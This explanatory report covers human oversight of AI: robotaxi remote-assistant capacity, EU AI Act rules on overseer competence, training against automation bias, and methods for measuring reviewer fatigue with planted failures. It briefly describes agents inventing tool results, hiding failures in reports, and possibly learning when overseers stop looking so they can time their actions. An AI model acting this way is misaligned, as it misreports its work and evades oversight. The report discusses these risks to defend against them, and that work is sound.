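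Even an accurate average would not show what happens when many cars need help at once. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights in a city with 800 of the 3,000 cars. The other 2,200 cars still occupy about 18 assistants, which leaves 52 for the city. If all 800 cars stop and request help together, and each answer takes a minute, the last car waits about 15 minutes, even though the ratio is still 43 cars per person.

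The queue may not clear after that. If each car reaches another dark junction five minutes after getting help, the 52 assistants can help each one only about once every 15 minutes. A car would spend roughly five minutes driving, one getting an answer and more than nine waiting. Its passengers may be safe while it waits, but it could be blocking an ambulance.

Keeping up with all 800 cars would take about 133 assistants for that city alone. A second office helps when the first loses power, but adds no capacity if its staff are already part of the 70. Taking cars off the road works better, because the 52 assistants could just about keep up with 300 cars. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and, when necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre. Aurora designs its trucks to pull over safely if nobody answers.

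Triage also becomes more valuable during an outage. A car stopped outside a fire station should come before one in a quiet side street, even if its request came later. Batching could save more time by applying an assistant's answer about a junction whose traffic lights are out to every car that reaches it. A mistake like the one about the school bus would then affect all of those cars, so a second person should check the answer first.

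## EU competence rules and experiments on training AI overseers

Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for the remote assistants of American robotaxis. The European Union does have general rules on the competence of people who oversee AI. These rules call for training but don't set its length or the standard an overseer has to reach, so each organisation has to work out which kinds of training help people catch an AI's mistakes.

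### What the AI Act requires

Suppose a bank buys an AI system from a software company to recommend whether to lend to each applicant, and a loan officer checks the recommendations. The AI Act treats this use as high-risk. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Three articles affect what the loan officer has to know and be able to do.

Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* concerns AI literacy and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level of AI literacy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Companies now have to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. If a third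 of the bank's loan officers failed a test after a reasonable course, the bank would probably still satisfy the new wording, though it might have struggled to defend itself under the old one.

An earlier draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, would have gone further by moving the duty from companies to the member states and the European Commission. The final text keeps a duty on companies and has the Commission publish practical examples of how to meet it. The EU justified the softer wording by arguing that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

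Article 14 covers how providers design high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the Act requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. The Act mentions automation bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The bank can easily document that it warned the loan officer about the bias, but a signed training record does not show that the officer checks recommendations any more carefully.

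Article 26(2) requires the bank, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). This is more demanding than Article 4, because a loan officer who failed the course might well lack the necessary competence.

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time.

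If the bank's system is already on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Public authorities using such systems must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The Commission can limit Article 14 for some products where other EU laws give at least equal protection, but it cannot limit Article 26 in this way. An ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 4 may be the only one of the three articles that applies to a company whose programmers approve the agent's requests.

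None of the three articles specifies training hours, an examination, a maximum number of alerts per person or a minimum hit rate. The European rules for airport screeners are much more specific about training hours and test intervals. A single figure would make little sense for a law that covers both loans and medical scans. But the bank could give its loan officer an excellent course and then only 30 seconds to review each application. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time, but the article does not state this explicitly. The Commission's guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 could settle the point, and the Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further technical standards without delay.

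### What overseers need besides knowledge

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws on work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), who proposed that an effective overseer needs causal power, access to information, self-control (which the EDPS describes as agency) and suitable motives. A course can help with some of these conditions, but employers have to provide the others.

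Causal power means the overseer can change what happens. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and better training for its members would not have given it that power.

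Access to information means having the information needed to judge whether an output is right. For the loan officer, this might include the applicant's original documents as well as the system's summary of them. The recommendation will usually fit the summary even if the system has misread a payslip, so an officer who sees only the summary could miss the error.

Self-control concerns whether overseers can act on their own judgement. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups and so determined how much help they got. The EDPS reports that the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An exhausted programmer who approves a request by reflex arguably lacks self-control too, even without pressure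 from a manager.

Suitable motives are the hardest of the four to teach. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management set volume targets. A 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, found a similar problem without explicit targets. In its experiments on hiring and lending decisions, 1,400 professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

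Article 26(2) covers most of this list but not motives. A bank could meet every requirement in the article and still pay its loan officers by the number of applications they complete.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight, each requiring different preparation. In handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, so the loan officer must be able to assess an application from scratch. Error detection requires the officer to notice when a recommendation is wrong even though the system seems to be working. Synergy means the officer and the system make better decisions together than either would alone, so the officer must accept good recommendations as well as correct bad ones. The researchers judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so attending a course counts only if it improves decisions.

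### Whether training reduces automation bias

The simplest training is to tell people that automation bias exists. Letting them experience it by showing them some incorrect recommendations should work better, because trainees who see only correct ones learn that checking is a waste of time. This approach reverses the method of Dratsch and colleagues, who began with correct suggestions to win the radiologists' trust.

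In a study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), operators experienced automation failures during training. The EDPS reports research showing that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias, but does not say by how much. It recommends that every course include cases in which the system was wrong.

A trial of such training has to measure how people treat correct advice as well as wrong advice. Otherwise its results cannot show whether trainees have learned to recognise errors or have only become suspicious of all advice. In the invented results below, both kinds of training raise the share of wrong recommendations that loan officers reject from 30% to 50%.

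| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| After training, more suspicious | 50% | 6% | 1.55 | 0.78 |
| After training, better at judging | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |

If the system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 recommendations, both groups catch 20 more errors than before, but the suspicious officers also reject 36 more correct recommendations. Only the other group has learned to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The suspicious officers' extra caution may still be worthwhile if missing an error does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation, but the bank could have got much the same result by asking officers to be stricter.

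Small trials are likely to miss this side effect. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, detecting the rise from 30% to 50% takes about 90 judgements of wrong advice in each group, while detecting the rise from 2% to 6% takes about 370 judgements of correct advice in each group, even if the judgements are independent. Researchers who collected only 90 of each per group would probably report that the training worked and had no significant side effects.

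In a 2025 trial, physicians with training in AI received wrong advice from a language model. That kind of trial can show whether trained people still follow bad advice, but measuring how much the training helped would require a comparable group with no training or a different course. The most useful comparison for employers would be between people who only hear about failures and people who practise on them, because warnings take minutes and practice can take days.

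Two other uncertainties affect how much a bank should spend on such practice. Its effect may fade after months of mostly correct recommendations, which would teach officers to trust the system again. It may also help only with the kinds of failure covered in the course, so officers who practised on misread payslips would still miss a case where the system had confused the applicant with someone else. A trial could check both by retesting officers after several months and including some unfamiliar errors.

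Two of the earlier cases give reasons for caution about training. In Wolfe's study of skin images, practice changed people's criterion but hardly changed their d′. The safety driver in Tempe had trained for almost exactly the hazard she missed, but training cannot help people who are not paying attention when the error appears.

The evidence is contradictory on whether employers can instead rely on the system's explanations to teach the officer when to doubt it. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues was more favourable to explanations, particularly when tasks were difficult, explanations were simple and good answers were rewarded. These findings could both be right if an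 explanation helps when it makes the recommendation easier to check, and harms when it only makes the recommendation more convincing. For example, "income too low" may sound reasonable to the loan officer, but "monthly income of €1,200, from page 2 of the payslip" shows the officer where to check.

### A curriculum for overseers

The following course combines the EDPS's minimum training content with proposals from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026). The parts have some support, but combining them is an inference, and nobody has tested the course as a whole.

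**Failure modes.** Overseers should learn what the system can do, where it tends to fail and how to respond to the most common failures. A loan officer might learn that the system handles salaried applicants well but misjudges seasonal income. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that people need to distinguish fluent output from correct output. This matters especially when reviewing agents, because an agent can invent the result of a tool it never ran or write a report that hides a failure. Reviewers should practise comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

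The course should also explain which mistakes matter most. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a hospital that misses a cancer. Some judgements, such as whether language is offensive, have no objectively right answer, so overseers need written criteria for them. Without these, two well-trained overseers may disagree because they apply different standards, which more practice will not fix.

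Trainees should work through past cases, some that the system got right and some that it got wrong, and get an explanation after each. They could record their own decision before seeing the system's, which would show how often its advice changes their minds and in which direction. This training could include the earlier proposals for a library of failed agent logs and for practice adapted to the errors each reviewer misses.

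**Unaided work.** Overseers should regularly do the underlying task without AI, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose the same, partly so that someone in the organisation still understands the work well enough to oversee it. The loan officer might decide ten applications a month alone. These could be old applications with known outcomes, so that an out-of-practice officer doesn't harm a real applicant. The decisions would also show whether the officer's skill is slipping, which is hard to see in ordinary work because the system's recommendation is always on the screen.

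Overseers need to be able to stop a system as well as notice that something is wrong. The EDPS wants training to cover the procedures for rejecting an output and the tools for regaining control. A realistic drill would start with an ambiguous alert and have the reviewer suspend a test agent, call the right person and explain the decision. OpenAI's responders investigated the alert of 27 June but let the run continue, so the drill should test whether reviewers decide to stop the agent, and not only whether they know how. Managers should take part, because the Polish advisers' experience suggests that an overseer's authority depends on how managers react when somebody uses it.

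Waymo recertifies its remote assistants every six months, but there is no good evidence that this is the right interval for people who review agents' logs. A fixed schedule is easy to administer, but some events should trigger retraining sooner, including a new version of the model, a reviewer's return from long leave, and several missed test cases of the same kind.

Not every overseer needs the whole course. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseers who check outputs as they appear, those who look for problems across many outputs, and those who enforce legal or contractual duties. The loan officer is in the first group and needs most of the error practice and drills. An analyst looking for drift in the lending system needs statistics more than practice with payslips. The EDPS also recommends adapting training to people's expertise, which would let an experienced lender spend less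 time on lending and more on how the system differs from a human colleague.

### Rotation and the design of the job

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that training will not be enough, because overseeing AI gradually weakens the abilities it requires. They also propose changes to schedules and roles. Their paper reviews other research and contains no new experiment, so the table compares their proposals with evidence from the cases above.

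| Proposal | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Good for watching signals that come and go; little benefit over breaks people choose for themselves in self-paced work |
| Rotation between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unaided work | Untested for AI overseers; in the laboratory, rest restored detection better than a change of task |
| Several people sharing a long or high-stakes run | Untested as a remedy for fatigue in AI overseers |
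| Training people to notice their own failing attention | Untested; some radiologists and airport screeners did well when they chose when to stop |
| Planted errors that trigger a break, rotation or retraining when missed | Airports use planted threats to assign training; their use to trigger breaks or rotation is untested |
| Overseers who gain nothing from approving the output | Untested, though Robodebt shows the danger of rewarding volume |

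Rotation has two purposes that can conflict. Moving people between tasks every few hours may keep them alert, while moving them out of the job after a fixed term, as Laux proposed in 2023 in work that the EDPS describes, is meant to keep them impartial. But fixed terms may also remove the reviewer who remembers a similar failure from two years ago. A compromise would be to rotate a minority of the team at a time and have those who leave add their most instructive cases to the training library.

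Separating the overseer from the person who benefits is easy at a bank but difficult in programming. The programmer who approves a coding agent's requests usually wants the task finished, so almost every approval brings a small reward. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* focuses on people in this double role. Requiring a second person's approval would be realistic only for a short list of actions, like the one suggested earlier for coding agents.

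Fatigue could also affect the AI. Developers often train models on people's approvals, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the model may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it. A developer could break the loop by independently checking a sample of approvals before training on them, which would be sensible even if the effect were small.

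The paper replies to three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper answers that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often as part of a long plan. It also cites users' accounts of fading attention, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Evaluating documents does differ from authorising actions, but essay writing is a poor guide to reviewing logs, and self-reports cannot show how many errors people miss. The objection is still open because no study has followed overseers for long enough to see whether they adapt.

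Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools. But they reply that a tired person may not read a better explanation, and that no interface can fix an excessive workload or a badly chosen overseer. This is convincing, although training has the same limits. Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers on the planted commands, so for some tasks a company may prevent more harm by improving the classifier than by training human overseers.

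Finally, oversight might become unnecessary if AI systems become reliably aligned with people's intentions. The paper responds that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that users can want conflicting things, so even a very good agent will sometimes do what somebody considers wrong. This reply is sound for current systems, but a more reliable agent would also make the overseer's job harder in the way Bainbridge described. Overseers would then have to practise on past errors to get the experience that the job no longer provides.

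## How to measure a review team across a shift

A reviewer can pass every course and still miss errors in the last hours of a shift. The design below would test whether this happens in a hypothetical team of ten who review alerts at the company from the first section. The company's monitor raises about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about ten are real. Each reviewer works eight hours, including an hour of breaks, and reads about 101 alerts at three minutes each.

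The team keeps four kinds of measure apart, because one can look healthy while another is getting worse.

| Measure | What the team records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Alerts per hour, share of working time they take, age of the oldest unread alert | Whether anyone reads carefully |
| Detection | Hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c | Whether the catch came in time |
| Response | Time from alert to correct intervention | Bad actions that raised no alert |
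| Whole system | Harm that passed both monitor and reviewer | Which of the two needs fixing |

### Alarm limits after Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several failings. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have had more time to work out that something was wrong with the valve.

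Two documents now set the usual limits for plant alarms. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, comes from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, is an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their figures together, using the previous edition of EEMUA 191:

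| Per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target average of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, and such targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. Many plants have struggled to meet them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) reports that about a third of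 37 operator consoles met the target of one alarm in ten minutes during normal operation.

The invented team could not adopt these limits unchanged. With the test items described below, each reviewer gets 109 alerts in a shift, or nearly 14 an hour, which is too many by the plant standard. But a log takes only three minutes to judge, and the reviewer does not have to wait for a chemical process to settle afterwards. Most log alerts can also wait in a queue, while an unanswered plant alarm may lead to an explosion. If each log took ten minutes, however, even 12 an hour would be twice what anyone could read. The IChemE Safety Centre says that its benchmarks apply to process industries with central control rooms and that others must calibrate their own.

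A more useful limit for log review is the share of working time that the alerts need:

load = alerts × minutes per alert / working minutes = 109 × 3 / 420 = 78%

The remaining 22% has to cover escalations, notes and surprises. For ten reviewers, that is 15.5 hours a day, enough to handle about 300 extra alerts if nobody needed the time for anything else. A faulty software update that set off 600 would leave a backlog overnight. The team therefore records both the average load and the age of the oldest unread alert, with separate figures for alerts that could involve severe harm. It should do this even when nothing seems wrong because, as Reid and colleagues warn, agents can produce more work than humans can review long before a failure is discovered.

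HSE's principles transfer better than its numbers. Every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out. If a reviewer can do nothing with an alert about an agent except close it, the alert probably shouldn't reach a person.

### Planted failures early and late

To measure detection, software plants four known failures among each reviewer's alerts in the first two hours of the shift and four more in the last two. These planted failures work like the fictional threats used at airports, with the same precautions against real consequences.

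Suppose the team wants to know whether the hit rate falls from 90% early in the shift to 75% late. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding a real fall of this size (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, the number of items needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97

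The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 100 items. At four items per period, one reviewer needs 25 shifts to reach that number, while ten reviewers together need three.

| Late hit rate, if early is 90% | Items in each period | Shifts for one reviewer | Days for the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 | 25 | 3 |
| 80% | 199 | 50 | 5 |
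| 85% | 686 | 172 | 18 |

Detecting a five-point fall in a single reviewer would take most of a working year, and by then the agents, the monitor and perhaps the reviewer's job would have changed. Individual measurement is therefore suited only to large declines. Even the 25-shift version needs 200 cases the reviewer has never seen and takes ten hours of reading. The team might measure everyone together for a week each month and run the full five weeks twice a year. It would plant a few items between these periods so that reviewers can't recognise a test from a sudden run of failures.

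Planting eight failures a day raises the share of bad items in a reviewer's queue from about 1% to 8%, which may make reviewers more willing to flag items while the planting lasts. The comparison between the two periods is still fair because both have the same number of planted failures.

The team also needs to know its false-alarm rate, which it can estimate from ordinary alerts, as an airport can from ordinary bags. Each two-hour period of the shift has about 250 ordinary alerts, so three days provide about 750 for each period. Whoever receives the escalations can record which were mistaken.

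As in the first section, the false-alarm rate helps explain a drop in the hit rate. If that rate falls from 4% early in the shift to 1% late, d′ has stayed at 3.0 and reviewers have only become more reluctant to flag. If it is still 4%, d′ has fallen from 3.0 to 2.4. Lapses of attention can produce a similar pattern, as they did in the laboratory, so one of the four items in each period should be unmistakable, such as a deleted customer database. A reviewer who misses that item probably did not take in the log.

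These values are less precise than they look. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a test with 100 bad and 100 clean cases estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 clean cases would reduce it to 0.16. By the same approximation, the difference in d′ between the invented team's two periods has a standard error of about 0.25 after three days, so only a fall of about 0.5 or more could be distinguished from chance.

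### Testing reviewers without the monitor's help

The monitor gives the reviewers a risk score with each alert, so a good result may be partly due to the score. Gan and Gan propose testing people both with and without their automated checker. Under the standard signal-detection model, the squares of d′ add when two sources of evidence are independent. In their example, people have a d′ of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25, equivalent to a d′ of 2.5.

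If the checker scores 2.5 by itself on the same cases, people are using all its evidence. If it scores higher, either its evidence overlaps with theirs or they are using it badly, for example by deferring to it when they know better. (A checker that reports only pass or fail will also show some shortfall, because it gives people less information than a graded score.)

The invented team could do this each quarter with 200 logs that show the monitor's score and 200 that don't. Half the logs in each set would contain failures. Ten people sharing the test would each spend two hours on it. Half the test should come late in a shift. If reviewers' d′ fell late in the shift without the score but held steady with it, the decline wouldn't show up in ordinary results until the monitor failed.

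### Pooling ten reviewers

A manager who pools the reviewers' results can measure the change in the team's hit rate in three days instead of five weeks, but can't tell which reviewers got worse. If the pooled rate falls from 90% to 75%, all ten reviewers may have dropped to 75%, or five may have dropped to 60% while the others stayed at 90%. An extra break for everyone makes sense in the first case. In the second, the manager should find out what the five have in common, such as a long commute or a difficult queue.

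The three days of data can't identify the five with confidence, because each reviewer has seen only 12 late items. A reviewer whose true catch rate was 60% would still catch nine or more of the 12 over a fifth of the time. The sample-size formula also treats every judgement as independent, though results from the same person or the same case tend to be similar. Comparing each reviewer's late results with their own early ones removes steady differences in skill. But if reviewers decline by very different amounts, testing the same ten people on more items won't show how a new recruit would do.

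The team should also report severe kinds of failure separately, as airports can for each type of threat, even though it will take longer to gather enough examples.

### Assigning shifts and breaks at random

The last two hours of a reviewer's shift usually fall at the same time each day, when the alerts may also be different from earlier ones. If triage software puts the most suspicious alerts first, reviewers see different alerts in the morning and afternoon even if the agents behave identically all day.

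Staggered shifts can separate time of day from time at work. Five reviewers work from 06:00 to 14:00 and five from 12:00 to 20:00, so between 12:00 and 14:00 the first group is in its last two hours and the second in its first two. Software assigns reviewers to the groups at random, and they swap after a week. Over ten working days, reviewers judge 200 planted items late in a shift and 200 early in a shift during the overlap, and every reviewer works in both conditions. The group that starts at 06:00 will probably have been awake longer, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole shift, including the early start.

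Case difficulty also needs balancing. Each planted case should go to some reviewers early in the shift and to others late, assigned at random. No reviewer should see the same case twice, and the software should spread each case over several days so that reviewers are less likely to recognise it from a conversation with colleagues.

The monitor should stay the same during a comparison, or the team should analyse each version separately. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested people who checked possible matches from four commercial face-recognition algorithms. These reviewers applied a less conservative criterion to pairs selected by one of the algorithms. Changing the monitor halfway through a study could likewise shift reviewers' criterion, and the shift could be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

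The same method can test remedies. Each day, the software could randomly assign half the team a one-hour break in the middle of the shift, and the other half two 30-minute breaks, one in the middle and one before the last two hours. Total rest is equal, so only its timing differs. Detecting an improvement in the late hit rate from 75% to 85% would take about 250 late items under each arrangement, or 13 working days.

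Shorter shifts are harder to test because they leave less time to read alerts. If all ten reviewers worked six hours with a 45-minute break, they would have 52.5 working hours for 54.5 hours of reading. The backlog would grow every day, and the pressure to catch up might cancel any gain in attention. The team could instead put a randomly chosen half of the reviewers on six-hour shifts at any one time, while keeping the number of alerts per working hour the same for everyone.

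### Catching the failure in time

An alert about an agent that is copying customer data may lose most of its value within minutes. For each planted failure, the team records when the alert arrived, when a reviewer opened it and when they chose the correct intervention, such as suspending the right agent. The time in the queue reflects staffing, while the time after opening depends more on the reviewer and the tools.

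The reviewer should also have to name the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models acted as the overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer identifies the requirement that was violated. Without this check, a reviewer who stops an agent for a harmless oddity would get credit for catching a leak they hadn't noticed.

An average response time is misleading if it leaves out misses. Suppose reviewers catch 90 of 100 failures early in the shift, 80 of them within 30 minutes. Late in the shift, they catch 75 of 100, 50 of them within 30 minutes. The average response time for caught failures may hardly change. But if every miss counts as "not in time", the rate of timely interventions falls from 80% to 50%, while the hit rate falls from 90% to 75%.

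Some systems hand control to a person instead of asking for a verdict. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed format for documenting what banks' agents may do, would measure the time until a person acknowledges the handover and the time until they have competent control. It would also record what the agent did in the meantime. Acknowledgement alone doesn't show that a reviewer has taken over, because someone who clicks "received" in ten seconds may need 15 minutes to understand the case.

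### Harm that passes both monitor and reviewer

The monitor flags 99% of the company's ten daily bad actions. If reviewers catch 90% of those, the system stops 0.99 × 0.90, or 89%, and about 1.1 bad actions a day get through. If reviewers catch 75% on average over the whole shift, 2.6 get through.

In the earlier calculation, raising the monitor's threshold cut its hit rate to 90% and the number of alerts to 46 a day. If having fewer alerts restored the reviewers' hit rate from 75% to 90%, the system would stop 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, of bad actions, up from about 74% now, and 1.9 a day would get through. But if reviewers already caught more than about 82% (0.81 / 0.99) with the full pile of alerts, raising the threshold would let more bad actions through. Turan reached a similar conclusion by simulating a reviewer who tires, but real reviewers might stay at 75% even with fewer alerts. The team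 should try the new threshold on a random half of its queues before relying on the calculation.

Failures planted among the alerts cannot test the monitor, because they bypass it. To test the whole system, the team also has to plant failures in a copy of the agents' action stream, where the monitor may miss them, and audit a random sample of the actions that raised no alert. The same record should include real incidents that surface later, weighted by the harm they caused, since ten misplaced files matter less than one emptied bank account.

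### Indirect signs that reviewers have stopped looking

Planted failures take time to prepare and read, while review software can record reviewers' ordinary behaviour continuously. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers override the system, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, although each of these signs also has innocent explanations.

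| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | Way to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reviews | Reviewers skim | They are more practised, or the display is clearer | Hit rate on planted cases of known difficulty |
| Fewer overrides | Reviewers approve by habit | The AI system makes fewer mistakes | Independent check of a random sample of approvals |
| Fewer requests for evidence | Reviewers have stopped investigating | The alert already includes what they need | Whether requests still rise for complicated or dangerous cases |

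*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats shorter reviews as more suspicious when approval rates stay constant. It also suggests checking whether people spend longer on complex work than on simple work. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on both a ten-line log and a thousand-line log may well be skimming, whatever their average review time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved 14.5 percentage points more of it in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The increase was associated with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Together, these findings make a general improvement in the agents or general leniency among reviewers a less likely explanation. Reviewers may have become careless, but they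 may also have learned which changes were safe or given the agents more suitable tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on which of the approved changes were faulty.

The approval rate also depends on which items reach the reviewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who used ordinary permission prompts approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown, or 40%. Those who had first written their own permission policy approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown. But the policy determined which actions led to a prompt, so the second group saw a different selection of actions and may not have been more careless.

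A reviewer can also be busy without looking at what matters. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible failure. They often missed these defects but remained highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Counting their checks would have made them look diligent. Indirect signs like this count are therefore too weak to judge a person by, and are best used to decide where to plant the next test items.

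### Gaming, surveillance and disputed labels

These measures become less informative once reviewers' pay or jobs depend on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A reviewer can leave a log open while away from the desk, or request extra evidence on every alert and read none of it. Reviewers can also warn each other about planted cases. The right-reason check makes lucky guesses less useful. The team could also stop publishing targets for review time, since review time is only informative when nobody is trying to hit a target.

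Managers who have promised good oversight have their own reason to distort the results, and might choose easy cases or quietly leave out the night shift. Someone outside the team should select the cases, and the organisation should write down how it will analyse the results before it sees them.

The agents should not have access to the measurements either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises the possibility that an agent could learn what its overseers are unlikely to inspect and adjust its plans or timing to match. A table showing that reviewers miss a quarter of failures after 18:00 would be useful to such an agent.

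Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They leave open how to balance the benefits against these risks. For the invented team, a reasonable arrangement would be:

- Reviewers know before they start that the company plants failures and records response times, though not when.
- Each reviewer sees their own results. A trainer sees them too, but line managers get only the team's figures.
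- The company deletes individual timings after the next measurement period and keeps them out of decisions about pay and dismissal. A separate examination can decide who is fit for the job.
- It does not record gaze or heart rate. *Looks Fine to Me* used such signals with volunteers, but an employee is less free to refuse.

Some apparent misses will be disagreements about what counts as a failure. If a tenth of the planted "failures" are acceptable, a perfect reviewer will score only 90%. Two experienced people should label each case independently, and the team should leave out any case on which they disagree. It can discuss those cases or use them to rewrite its criteria. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes a comparable system for checking exam questions, in which known cases appear in the review queue and two people do one of the reviews. Reviewers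 who pass everything may receive more training.

Reviewers should be able to appeal a miss. Because they will rarely appeal a hit, deleting only the misses they contest would raise everybody's score, especially in whichever period had more misses. When an appeal succeeds, the team should therefore remove that case from every reviewer's results in both periods.

### Rules for acting on the results

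The team should agree on its rules before the first measurement, while nobody knows whom the rules will inconvenience. The figures below are starting points for this invented team. Another organisation would have to set its own based on the harm its agents could do.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A reviewer misses an unmistakable planted failure, or two of the four in the last two hours | That reviewer takes a break at once |
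| The team's late hit rate is significantly below its early one | The team adds a break before the last two hours and tests its timing by random assignment |
| A reviewer catches under 80% over 25 shifts in both periods, or repeatedly misses the same kind of failure | Retraining on those cases, then a period of supervised work |
| Load exceeds 90% of working time for three days, or the reviewers' average hit rate falls below 82% | Trial of a higher alert threshold, with severe categories exempt |
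| Load is under 50% and audits find real problems among unflagged actions | Trial of a lower alert threshold |
| A severe alert waits longer than the time in which the harm would occur, or a severe failure passes both monitor and reviewer | The company halts the agents' actions of that kind |

Weak evidence is enough to give a reviewer a break, because an unnecessary break does little harm. A single ordinary miss is still a poor trigger, because a reviewer with a true hit rate of 90% will miss at least one of eight planted failures on 57% of shifts. Using that trigger would send over half the team on a break every day. The same reviewer will miss two or more of the four failures planted late in the shift on only about 5% of shifts, which is roughly one false trigger every two days across the team.

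Retraining takes longer and may damage a reviewer's confidence, so it should wait for the 25 shifts unless the same person keeps missing the same kind of failure. Reviewers should also be retrained only if they do badly early in the shift as well as late, because retraining won't fix tiredness. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing the supervised return from nuclear power. An American reactor operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. For log reviewers, they would base the minimum practice on the detection rate the organisation needs rather than on hours.

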